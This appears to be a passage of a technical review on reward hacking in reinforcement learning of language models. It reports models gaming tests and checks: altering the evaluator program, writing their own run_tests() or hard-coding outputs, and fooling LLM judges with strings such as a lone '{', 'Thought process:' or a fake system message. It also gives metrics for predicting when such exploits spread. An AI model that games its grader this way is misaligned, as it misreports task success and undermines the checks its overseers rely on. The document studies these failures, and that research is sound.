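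### Three explanations for the gains

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved and runs with it sometimes declined, the reverse of what Shao and colleagues found. They also calculated that, at their settings, the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

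The experiments are better evidence than that ratio, because the two parts grow at different rates. Under coin flips, the ordinary part is random and grows with the square root of the number of steps, while a small bias in a constant direction grows in proportion to the number of steps. A bias one seventeenth as large as the ordinary part at each step would catch up after about 300 steps ($17^2 = 289$).

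Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 unclipped steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model did not gain as much as the 7B one. They conclude that the model's strength matters, because a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers that a coin flip could reward. In their analysis, if $n_c$ of $G$ responses are correct, random rewards cost the correct ones an average of

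$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

in total centred reward, compared with a perfect checker. In a group of 16, this loss is 4 with eight correct responses and 1.75 with fourteen. But a perfect checker would give the correct responses exactly this amount, so under coin flips they are left with zero on average, however strong the model is. The analysis explains why strong models fluctuate less during training, but doesn't explain why they improve.

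A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On the study's newly written problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. This fits another result from Shao and colleagues, whose weak and random rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, which was held after the models' training data ended.

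Contamination cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards either, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also got them on synthetic problems. They trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, when training on more selected data had begun. Both versions learned from the same two sets of stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs per set for each version. The earlier version started at 2.5% and gained an average of 0.6 points with one set and 2.9 with the other. The later version started at 13.5% and gained 4.5 and 13.7. Since the responses and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models being trained.

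The later version's best run reached 80%, but the best of 16 runs mostly reflects how widely the results varied. Random variation can also raise the average when accuracy starts low, because accuracy has more room to rise than to fall. For example, if chance moves the logit of accuracy up by 2 in half of the runs and down by 2 in the rest, accuracy that began at 13.5% ends at 53.6% or 2.1%, an average gain of 14 points. Starting from 2.5%, the average gain is 6 points. This effect might explain part of the difference between the two versions, but it can't explain a gain that starts from 49.4%, where the effect nearly vanishes.

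The prompt also affected accuracy. Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens and trained a somewhat later version, which started at 20.5% accuracy. The best of 32 runs reached 68.5% when an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens, but accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% without the instruction. The instruction presumably led the model to write something like mathematical reasoning, which random updates could then make more common.

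In October 2026 Gupta and Joshi still listed the cause of these gains as an open question, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping settings and models. This matters for hidden rewards because a behaviour can spread during training without any reward for it. When Shao and colleagues rewarded the string "python", more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code after 20 steps. When they assigned rewards by coin flip, the share also rose, but more gradually. To show that a feature spread because of a bonus, a developer needs a comparison run without the bonus, or with a random one of the same size.

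### Exploits that work only sometimes

A policy can also have partial control. Suppose it writes a certain string with probability $p$, and the scorer then adds the bonus $w$ with probability $q$. The expected gradient on the string's logit is $w\,q\,p(1-p)$, which is $q$ times the gradient for a fully reliable string. The reward variance due to the response is $w^2q^2p(1-p)$, and the variance due to the scorer's randomness is $w^2pq(1-q)$. With $p=q=1/2$ and $w=1$, these are 1/16 and 1/8, so only a third of the variance comes from the response. For a rare string, that share is close to $q$. Under plain gradients, a string that works half the time still spreads, but takes twice as long.

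Some strings seem unreliable only because they work on some prompts and not on others. The judge that accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems may accept it every time on those problems. The average push towards using the bracket is the same as if it succeeded at random 63% of the time, but a policy that can recognise those problems could learn to use the bracket only on them.

Gupta and Joshi report that in the experiments with keywords, training did not exploit a false positive that fired only half the time. Halving the push toward the trigger doesn't explain this by itself, but in those experiments a false positive also added nothing to an answer that was already right. If the policy is right with probability $a$, the trigger causes a false positive with probability $q$, and using the trigger doesn't affect accuracy, then the trigger raises the expected reward by $(1-a)\,q$. With $q=1/2$,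 this is 0.40 at 20% accuracy and 0.05 at 90%. At 90% accuracy, a trigger that lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points would lower the expected reward. An unreliable exploit may therefore lose its value while the policy is still discovering it.

### Exploits beyond the policy's skill

A policy sometimes attempts an exploit it can't yet carry out. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and gave them access to the program that evaluated their answers. No prompt suggested that they use it. From the first training step, the models tried to alter the evaluator in many rollouts, but most attempts earned no reward. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly went back to solving the problems. They then began altering the evaluator successfully, and this behavior soon dominated. The pattern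 appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

A developer who counted attempts at the start would have found a high rate, but the scorer rewarded successful attempts, and those were rare. If an attempt succeeds with probability $s$ and an honest solution with probability $a$, training makes attempts more likely only while $s$ is greater than $a$. In the first steps $s$ was close to zero, so training made attempts rarer. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase taught the models what a passing output looks like, which improved their later attempts. Training may also have amplified a few successful attempts that remained after the decline. Their evidence does not distinguish between these explanations.

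EleutherAI failed to get exploits from Qwen 3 models by reinforcement learning, except when the prompt asked the models to look for exploits. Changing the mix of loopholes, changing the training settings, and giving feedback on a first attempt all made little difference. The loopholes and checkers were the same whether or not the prompt asked for exploits, so the models had at least some of the skill needed and rarely used it unasked. Fine-tuning on examples likewise mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. Lack of skill does seem to have limited Qwen 3 4B, which failed to find many kinds of exploit, and Llama models, which were much worse at finding exploits on request.

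In other cases the policy has the skill but gains little by using it. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes seven attempts to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO to exploit flawed rewards in Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word. The rewards gave points for letters in the guesses, and some versions gave more for correct letters in the wrong place than for those in the right place. A policy could therefore collect points without trying to finish the game. In early attempts, the policies became better players instead. Two of them solved 66.5% and 68% of their games, compared with 57.5% for the model they both started from.

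The author then used a program that knew the hidden word to calculate how much more exploiting the reward earned than normal play. The advantage was only 0.03 to 0.04, but it rose to about 1.2 when the reward added up points over all guesses, so that longer games earned more. With this reward, point-collecting appeared during training but disappeared by the final checkpoint, even in a run without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The same small model did learn to exploit the reward when trained on the moves of a scripted player, so size alone did not prevent it. A possible reason for the failure in reinforcement learning is that collecting points takes several coordinated guesses, and a single odd guess in an otherwise normal game earns little. Each setting had only one seed.

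### A definition of control and how to estimate it

These cases suggest a definition that separates control from the starting rate. For a yes-or-no bonus, let

$$K = P(\text{bonus}\mid\text{attempt}) - P(\text{bonus}\mid\text{no attempt}),$$

where both probabilities refer to the same prompts and the same policy, and an attempt is a response in which the policy does what might earn the bonus. In the one-logit model, with $p$ now the rate of attempts, the expected gradient from the hidden reward is

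$$w\,K\,p(1-p).$$

$K$ is 0 for the sport bonus and the coin flip, 1 for "morning", and $q$ for a string that works with probability $q$. In Wu and Tang's runs, $p$ was high at the start and $K$ was close to zero. In EleutherAI's runs without the request, $p$ was low, but $K$ was well above zero for some exploits. In the first Wordle runs, the gain from a successful attempt, $w$, was tiny. If an attempt also lowers the intended reward by $c$ on average, the push becomes $(wK-c)\,p(1-p)$, and the attempt spreads only if $wK$ exceeds $c$.

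If a feature is already fairly common, a developer can estimate its variance parts from rollouts sampled before training. Half the average squared difference between two scores of the same response estimates the noise part. Half the average squared difference between the scores of two different responses to the same prompt estimates the noise and response parts together. For the coin flip, both figures are 1/4, so the response part is 0. For "morning", they are 0 and 1/4, so the response part is 1/4. A program that always gives the same text the same score has no noise part, so each response needs to be scored only once.

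The policy may not be able to control a feature even when most of the feature's variance comes from the response. Suppose the scorer adds a bonus when the response has an even number of letters. The bonus depends only on the response, but a small model that can't keep count while writing can't earn it deliberately. Asking the model to write an even number of letters would reveal this, because it would earn the bonus about half the time with or without the request. This test also works for features too rare to appear in ordinary samples. If the feature is a plain string, the developer can insert it into existing responses and score them again without using the model.

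Asking is less reliable for difficult exploits. A model may refuse or misunderstand the request, which makes $K$ look too small, and the request may supply a hint that the model lacks during training. Skill also changes during training. Wu and Tang's models went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding within a few dozen steps. Testing a stronger model on the same scorer gives some idea of what $K$ could become if the model learned the missing skill during training.

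## Can one predict before training which feature will be exploited, and when?

Before reinforcement learning begins, a developer can measure how often the policy produces a feature and how reliably the feature earns its reward. Lyu and colleagues tested whether these two measurements predict which of several competing exploits training will pick up first. They worked with judges of mathematics answers and defined the *exposure* of a pattern as

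$$N\cdot\hat p\cdot\text{FPR}.$$

Exposure is the number of rewarded responses per training step that the policy would collect through the loophole if training never changed the policy. It equals $N \times \hat p \times \mathrm{FPR}$, where $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat p$ is the pattern's starting rate, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of problems on which it accepts the pattern as a correct answer. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy writes 2.46% of the time and the judge accepts 69% of the time has an exposure of about 4.3.

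### Fourteen patterns and seven judges

The fourteen patterns come from published work on fooling judges. They include a lone symbol, a block of random characters, the word "True", the opener "Thought process:" with no work after it, and text that imitates a system message. For each pattern, the researchers chose one string in advance, or generated new random characters for each problem, and counted how often each judge accepted it on 471 problems. They tested exact strings because a string's acceptance rate can be up to 67 percentage points away from the average for its kind.

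xVerify, a small model built for checking answers, was the most robust of the seven judges. It accepted each string on at most 0.4% of the problems, while other judges accepted some strings on most problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model from 2026, accepted almost nothing except "{", which it accepted on 84.7% of the problems.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, hardly ever produces these patterns by itself, so the researchers planted the strings in its 2,000 fine-tuning examples. Each string appeared in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers divided the strings into three groups and rotated the three shares among the groups in a Latin square. This gave three starting policies, with a different share for each string in each policy. The design separates the two factors in exposure, because a judge's false-positive rate for a string stays the same while the string's share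 of the examples changes thirteenfold.

Lyu and colleagues then sampled the starting policies, recorded the exposures and trained with GRPO for 300 steps. Of the 36 main runs, 24 combined four core judges with two problem sets and the three starting policies. Another nine used three held-back judges to check whether the results carried over, and the last three were controls without planted patterns.

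The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs, always on problems that were hard for it. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest starting rate in 2. In 5 runs, it ranked first on neither factor.

Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting whether a pattern gets exploited at all. The researchers paired every exploited pattern in the core runs with every unexploited one. The exploited pattern had the higher exposure in 97.4% of pairs, the higher false-positive rate in 93.7% and the higher starting rate in 84.7%, with ties counted as half. Many patterns are easy to rule out because the judge almost never accepts them. The planted shares spanned only a factor of thirteen, while natural starting rates can differ by many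 orders of magnitude. The experiment may therefore understate how much the starting rate matters.

Exposure also helps explain why, in the earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, the policy exploited the more accurate of two related judges and not the other. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the less accurate judge, from which it derives. On the hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. That was also the only run in which any pattern's exposure under the less accurate judge reached 1.92, the lowest exposure of any exploited pattern in the main runs. In eight of the nine runs with held-out judges, a threshold of 1.92 correctly predicted whether exploitation would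 occur.

### Runs with two patterns, and runs with one pattern blocked

Planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, so Lyu and colleagues prepared six more starting policies with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that the pattern with the higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two factors. In one pair, the judge accepted a sham explanation on 90% of problems and an appeal to authority on 61%, so the explanation had the higher false-positive rate. But the policy wrote the appeal about four to six times as often, which gave it the higher exposure. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

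The researchers also repeated four of the main runs with one pattern blocked by a rule, as a developer might do after discovering a loophole. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy still exploited the same pattern first as in the original runs. In the other two they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first, and the policy exploited another, only 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the first one in the original runs.

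The table counts the runs in which each measure correctly named the first exploited pattern.

| Measure | 12 main runs with exploitation | 6 runs with two patterns | 4 runs with one pattern blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Starting rate alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The 12 main runs share three starting policies, so they are not independent tests. There are nine starting policies in total, including those with two patterns. Exposure predicted correctly for all nine, the false-positive rate for two, and the starting rate for four. The researchers also chose the additional runs to make the measures disagree, so these runs make a single factor look like a worse predictor than it would be in general.

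The one failure shows what exposure leaves out. Exposure favoured text that posed as a system message, but the judge accepted this text on only 30% of problems, and it already accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary responses. Writing the fake system message therefore raised the expected reward by only about 0.04, and the pattern did not spread. In terms of the definition of control, $K$ was close to zero. Lyu and colleagues tried a refined score that takes this into account,

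$$\hat p\,\frac{\text{FPR}-q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}},$$

where $q_0$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns in 99.3% of pairs, but it also named the wrong pattern in this run. The pattern that won had an exposure of 2.04, and the one that the refined score preferred had 2.15. In the two-pattern runs, by contrast, the winner's exposure was always more than twice that of its rival. Exposure seems reliable when one pattern is clearly ahead, and there is little evidence that it can decide a close race.

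### Onset at a fixed number of rewards

Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation begins. Onset here is the step at which a pattern meets the researchers' criterion for exploitation, the sustained rise of five percentage points. Over the 12 first exploits in the main runs, the onset step $t$ followed

$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03\,\log(\text{exposure}),$$

or about 280 divided by the exposure. Before onset, each exploited pattern in the main runs had earned between 234 and 804 rewards.

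The one-logit model gives a reason for both results. If other responses earn nothing, a rare pattern with probability $p$ that the judge accepts with probability $q$ grows under the plain-gradient law as $dp/dt = c\,q\,p^2$, where $c$ depends on the learning rate. The wait is therefore inversely proportional to $q\,p_0$, and so to exposure. The number of rewards collected while the pattern grows from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is

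$$\int N q\,p\,dt = \frac{N}{c}\,\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

This number doesn't depend on $q$ and depends only logarithmically on the starting rate. Patterns with very different exposures should therefore take off after a similar number of rewards, and the one rewarded most often takes off first.

The timing is much less precise than the ranking. In the two-pattern runs, onset came at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. All six onsets fell inside the 90% prediction windows, but these windows were wide, with one running from step 44 to step 153.

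The formula also suggests that the threshold of 1.92 depends partly on the length of training. It predicts onset near step 280 at an exposure of 1, just before these runs ended. Without planted patterns, the policy's total exposure would be below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every pattern. The formula would then predict onset after roughly 10,000 steps, though this extrapolates far beyond the data.

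### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it cannot predict which exploit will dominate at the end of training. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern had its onset 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300.

One of the pairs shows why. The policy wrote "{" in 2.46% of its responses, and the judge accepted it on 69% of problems. It wrote "Thought process:" in 0.66% of responses, and the judge accepted that on 86%. At the start the judge accepted about 21% of responses, so a response with "{" earned 0.48 more reward than average and one with "Thought process:" earned 0.65 more. Weighted by how often each appeared, "{" received almost three times as much reinforcement. But once "{" filled most of the groups, the average reward rose towards 0.69, so a response with "{" earned no more than average, while one with "Thought process:"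 still earned 0.17 more.

A higher-reward pattern can replace the first exploit only if the policy also still samples that pattern. In one run, the pattern with the higher false-positive rate had disappeared from the responses by the time it would have had the advantage, and the first exploit persisted. In all six runs with a second onset, including two main runs and one with a blocked pattern, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the earlier one.

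### Predictions without planted patterns

The evidence so far comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, using artificially raised starting rates and a list of patterns the researchers already knew. A larger policy might find exploits that are not on the list, and nobody would have computed an exposure for those.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea to behaviours that a model already has after supervised fine-tuning. If a share $p$ of rollouts shows a behaviour, and these rollouts score $g$ within-group standard deviations above the alternatives, the log-odds $L$ of the behaviour change at the rate

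$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,p(1-p),$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. Apart from the constants, this is the one-logit model again, with $g$ in place of the bonus. The developers fitted the constant to one run and reused it for others. They report that starting rate and reward advantage together predict how alignment-related behaviours change better than the starting rate does. By the equation, a behaviour with $g$ near zero stays at its starting rate however common it is.

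In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) rewarded programs that passed the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. With so few tests, a wrong program sometimes passes. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set of tests. These counts predicted well which tasks would later reward failing programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

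Even so, the share of these false positives did not grow over 400 training steps, or when the run was extended to 800. It was at its long-run level from the first steps. In two other model families, the share stayed flat in one and fell in the other. Part of the reason may be that a correct program earns the same reward as a wrong one that passes, so the reward does not favor the wrong one. The errors also had little in common. All 55 wrong programs in the largest category were different, so rewarding one would have done little to reinforce the others. A high rate of undeserved reward therefore shows where the grader fails, but it does not show whether training will make the failure more common.

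### Simulating a whole training run

A developer choosing a learning rate or an order of prompts needs to know how these choices affect the time of onset. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) presents a simulator for this purpose, built from 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems. The runs used two models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, and 33 training recipes, each consisting of a starting policy, the prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt. *SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the loophole, a much later point than the five-point rise in the experiments with judges.

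Most of the runs had a loophole in the tests. The prompt included the name of the function that would evaluate the model's solution, `run_tests()`, but not its code. The model could write its own version of the function, and a solution that passed it earned full reward. In a smaller set of runs, the model could earn full reward by hard-coding the outputs of the examples in the prompt.

The simulator ignores the model's parameters and the text it writes. For every prompt it keeps only three probabilities: that a response is correct, that it exploits the loophole, and that it does neither. It starts from the measured frequencies of the untrained policy, and then repeats the following steps:

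1. It selects the prompts that the recipe schedules for this step and draws simulated responses for each according to the current probabilities.
2. It rewards each response and calculates its group-relative advantage.
3. It uses the results to update the probabilities for every prompt, including those that were not in the batch.

The third step works with log-odds. Let $\Delta$ hold the changes in log-odds since the start of training, with one entry per prompt for correct responses and one for exploits. Leaving out a running average that smooths the updates, the rule is

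$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t\odot\Delta_t + b_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The term with $A_t$ strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and $b_t$ adds new ones. Both depend on the rewards in the batch through learned weights, which describe how strongly a rewarded response to one prompt affects each of the others. Deng and colleagues fitted these weights to real runs by making the observed behaviour as probable as possible.

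In the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model, all with the same recipe, and used it to predict the median onset for each of eight recipes on the 4B model. For comparison, they also predicted each recipe's median onset from five real runs of that recipe. The table gives the average relative error.

| Recipe for the 4B model | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, first seed | 13% | 17% |
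| Random order, second seed | 14% | 28% |
| Exploit-prone prompts first | 8% | 27% |
| Exploit-prone prompts last | 18% | 45% |
| Easy prompts first | 10% | 9% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19% | 40% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8% | 22% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

Across the eight recipes, the rank correlation between predicted and actual onset was 0.85 for the simulator and 0.67 for the median of five real runs. The real runs predict less well because onset varies a great deal between runs that differ only in their random seed, so a median of five is noisy, whereas the simulator can average over a hundred simulated runs.

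The two zeros probably arise because Deng and colleagues set the onset of a run that never reaches 50% to its last step. If most runs with the lower learning rate never reached 50%, both methods would have zero error without having to predict when onset occurs. Excluding the recipe with that learning rate, the average error in the simulator is 12.9%, still far lower than in the real runs.

### Starting rate, rollouts, learning rate and prompt order

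Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher starting rate of exploitation can take substantially longer to reach onset than one that hardly exploits at the start. In Prime Intellect's planted-word experiments, more common words mostly spread sooner, but those experiments changed only the word and kept the starting policy fixed, so the two results may not conflict. Two starting policies can also differ in how well they solve the problems honestly and how often their attempts at an exploit succeed. Deng and colleagues also counted some failed attempts as exploits, although these earn no reward for exploiting.

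An average rate also doesn't show how the exploit is distributed over prompts. Suppose two policies each exploit 1% of the time on average. The first exploits at that rate on every prompt, while the second exploits half the time on 2% of the prompts and never on the rest. In the one-logit model, the initial push is proportional to the average of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099 for the first policy and 0.0050 for the second. Whether the second policy's exploit then spreads to other prompts depends on how much the prompts have in common, which the starting rate doesn't measure.

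With the starting policy held fixed, more rollouts per prompt could make onset earlier, as one would expect for a rare exploit. But the number of prompts per step stayed at 16, so a run with 64 rollouts per prompt used 1,024 responses per step instead of the usual 256, and onset at an earlier step may not mean onset after fewer responses. Changing the learning rate also shifted onset. If the explanation of the two zeros is right, lowering the rate from $7\times10^{-5}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$ delayed onset past the end of most runs.

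The exploit also began earlier when training started with easy prompts, a common practice, than with many other prompt orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard prompts are left for the end, when few correct solutions compete with the exploit.

They then used the simulator to pick the four best prompt orders from a manually designed collection, and trained real models on them. Exploitation became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders (random, exploit-prone prompts first, exploit-prone prompts last, and easy prompts first). Before onset, models trained on the selected orders also produced correct solutions without exploits slightly more often (4.7% in relative terms). Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79.

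This is the best evidence that such predictions are useful, because real runs confirmed the choices. But it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the simulator, because the researchers had designed the orders to delay exploitation and did not train on the designs that the simulator ranked lower. Some of those might have done equally well.

Besides information about the starting policy, the simulator needs reference runs in the same environment, with prompts from the same pool, and a detector that recognises the exploit. The ten runs of the 0.6B model took about 133 GPU-hours, roughly as much as three runs of the 4B model, so the method saves compute only when there are many recipes to compare. The researchers also sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems before training, about a million in all, compared with about 50,000 in an average 4B run at the usual batch size. The simulator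 can't predict a loophole that nobody has yet seen a model exploit, because there are no examples of the exploit to fit it to.

### Exposure within a run and onset across recipes

The two studies fit together if one writes the time of onset as

$$t \approx \frac{C}{\text{exposure}},$$

where $C$ stands for everything that the patterns in a run have in common, including the learning rate, the prompts and the honest answers they compete with. When two patterns compete within one run, $C$ is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. If one has an exposure of 4 and the other of 2, the first should take off in about half the time, whatever $C$ is. Between two recipes, $C$ can differ, and a recipe with twice the exposure can still have the later onset if its $C$ is more than twice as large.

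The experiments with judges show how easily $C$ changes. The formula with 280 steps came from runs with fourteen planted patterns. When Lyu and colleagues planted only two, with the same training settings, onset came about a third earlier than predicted. The predicted ranking was still right in all six runs, because the change helped both patterns in each run equally.

Even within a run, exposure needs adjusting if the feature can appear in good answers. The judge-fooling patterns replace the answer, so a response cannot contain both a pattern and real mathematical work. But a planted word or a line of self-praise can appear alongside an honest attempt. The definition of exposure used for judges does not account for how often such a feature appears in good answers, a frequency that Wang and colleagues linked to the time of onset.

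### Looking for an exploit before it is common

When a starting rate is too low to measure by ordinary sampling, a developer might try to estimate it indirectly. EleutherAI tested *importance sampling*, which draws from a different distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for the difference. Let $y$ be the opening words of a model's reasoning, with probability $p(y)$ under the model of interest and $q(y)$ under the sampler. Then

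$$P(\text{exploit}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{exploit}\}\right].$$

If the sampler produces an opening one time in ten and the model produces it one time in a million, an exploit that follows that opening counts as 0.00001 of an exploit.

EleutherAI got suitable openings by fine-tuning a copy of GPT-OSS-20B on exploits without any reasoning, then letting the copy reason before answering. The model being studied continued from the first words of that reasoning. It was learning to exploit through supervised fine-tuning on other kinds of loophole, so the researchers could compare the estimates with direct counts as exploits became more common.

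The early estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint the method gave a rate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave 2.9 in 10,000. In a training run with a million responses, a developer would expect no exploits based on the first rate and about 290 based on the second. The estimates came close to the direct counts only when exploits were common enough to measure by direct sampling.

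The reason is that the method searches for reasoning that deliberately leads to an exploit, but most of the early exploits looked accidental. Of the 56 exploits that the researchers found at the third checkpoint, 62.5% had no exploit-related words in their reasoning. Two checkpoints later, the share had fallen to 16.7%.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated six cases in which exploitation later exceeded 10% from ten in which it did not. However, eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, which made this much easier than predicting the outcome of a single reinforcement learning run.

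*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* looks for an early sign of exploitation in what a model can explain about its tests. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a flawed test program. At regular intervals, they showed it a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Two other language models scored the answers. The three abilities crossed a common threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103, while exploitation first stayed above 25% at about step 164.

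A combined score, the share of known exploits for which the model did well on all three questions, passed 0.35 about 40 steps before that onset. The researchers call this threshold descriptive, and a developer could not have known it in advance. The comparison between checkpoints is more convincing. Among checkpoints where the model exploited less than 5% of the time, the exploitation rate 20 steps later was 37% if the score was high and 5% if it was low.

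The score also indicated a risk that was not visible in the current rate of exploitation. When the researchers switched an exploiting model to a correct reward, exploitation fell from 40% to 3% within 80 steps, but the score hardly changed. After they restored the flawed reward, exploitation returned to 25% in only 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Again, a low rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of the time of onset.

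A low score does not guarantee safety either. In these experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 0.10 and exploited the tests in 8% of its responses. But a policy of the same size learned to answer mathematics problems with "{". A policy can learn this without understanding the judge, as long as it sometimes writes the string and the string is rewarded.

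## How does the difficulty of the intended task change the outcome?

Two sets of experiments seem to conflict on how difficulty affects exploitation. In Prime Intellect's exercise task, "silver" spread fastest when the model either could not meet the conditions or already met them, and slowest when it could still improve. In the experiments with judges, Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems.

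### Hard and easy mathematics problems

Lyu and colleagues sampled the base model eight times on each of 21,845 candidate problems. Problems it solved once or twice formed a hard pool, on which its accuracy was 16.6%, and those it solved five to seven times formed an easy pool, on which its accuracy was 76.1%. The researchers then compared twelve pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same judge, starting policy and random seed, and only the pool differed.

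In seven of the twelve pairs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard pool but none on the easy one. In the other five, it exploited none on either pool. If difficulty made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 1.6% of the time.

The judges were just as easy to fool on easy problems, accepting 14.7% of the judge-fooling responses in both pools early in training. Some patterns did not spread on the easy pool even though they were common enough, with exposures of up to 9.4, far above the threshold of 1.92.

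The pools did differ in how many other responses earned the reward. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. If a judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, each accepted response has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}},$$

which comes to between 1.7 and 2.0 on the hard pool and between 0.7 and 0.8 on the easy one. An accepted exploit is often the only success in its group on a hard problem, while on an easy problem it is one of about five. Lyu and colleagues put the difference at a factor of about 2.6.

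The two pools also mix problems from two collections in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the only cause. The advantages differ by about as much on problems from one collection, DeepScaleR (1.7 to 2.0 versus 0.8 to 0.9), but Lyu and colleagues did not train on pools from a single collection.

Neither pool includes problems that the model always or never solved in eight attempts. These runs therefore don't test the extremes at which "silver" spread fastest, and there may be no conflict. Both pools do fall within the range that Prime Intellect's customer guide, *End-to-End Training Run*, recommends for training, which is a starting reward between roughly 10% and 80%. On the hard pool, 12 of the 21 runs with planted patterns ended in exploitation, so using tasks in the recommended range does not reliably protect against this kind of exploit.

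Competing gradients can't easily explain the difference between the pools either. A yes-or-no reward has a standard deviation of 0.40 when the judge accepts 20% of responses and 0.48 when it accepts 65%, so the rewards varied almost as much on hard problems as on easy ones, and the policy had room to improve on both.

### Added and substituting rewards

A possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that the two kinds of hidden reward contribute to the score differently. "Silver" earns an *added* reward, a bonus on top of the reward for meeting the conditions, so even a perfect text scores higher with the word. A string that fools the judge earns a *substituting* reward, which replaces the reward for a correct answer and can't exceed it, so a policy that already solves the problem gains nothing by writing "{" instead.

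Take the added reward first, with a score of $(1-w)\cdot\text{visible} + w\cdot\text{hidden}$. If the word has no connection with the visible score, texts with it score $w$ more on average than texts without it. Write $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_h$ for the standard deviations of the visible and hidden parts within a large group. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole score then gives an advantage gap of

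$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{(1-w)^2\sigma_v^2 + w^2\sigma_h^2}}.$$

Suppose $w$ is 0.2 and the word appears in 5% of the texts, so $\sigma_h$ is about 0.22. If $\sigma_v$ is 0.3, the gap is about 0.8. If every text has the same visible score, $\sigma_v$ is 0 and the gap is about 4.6. The bonus is the same in both cases, but in the first the visible part contributes 97% of the variance and therefore nearly all of the denominator. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect for summed rewards in general, where a component that varies on a large scale can dominate the denominator and suppress the signal from smaller ones. If the components are correlated, their covariances also enter the denominator.

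The difference is smaller in small groups, because many don't contain the word. In groups of eight, the average push towards the word is about 3.4 times as strong when the visible score is flat as when it follows a bell curve, compared with 5.6 times in large groups.

For a substituting reward, suppose the judge accepts the exploit with probability FPR and accepts a share $q$ of all responses. The exploit then earns $\text{FPR}-q$ more than the average response. While it is still rare, its expected advantage is

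$$\frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

With an FPR of 0.6, this is 1.0 at $q=0.2$ and about −0.1 at $q=0.65$. The same string raises the policy's reward on hard problems but lowers it on easy ones, where the policy's ordinary answers succeed more often than the string does. The factor of 2.6 understates this difference because it leaves out the times the judge rejects the string.

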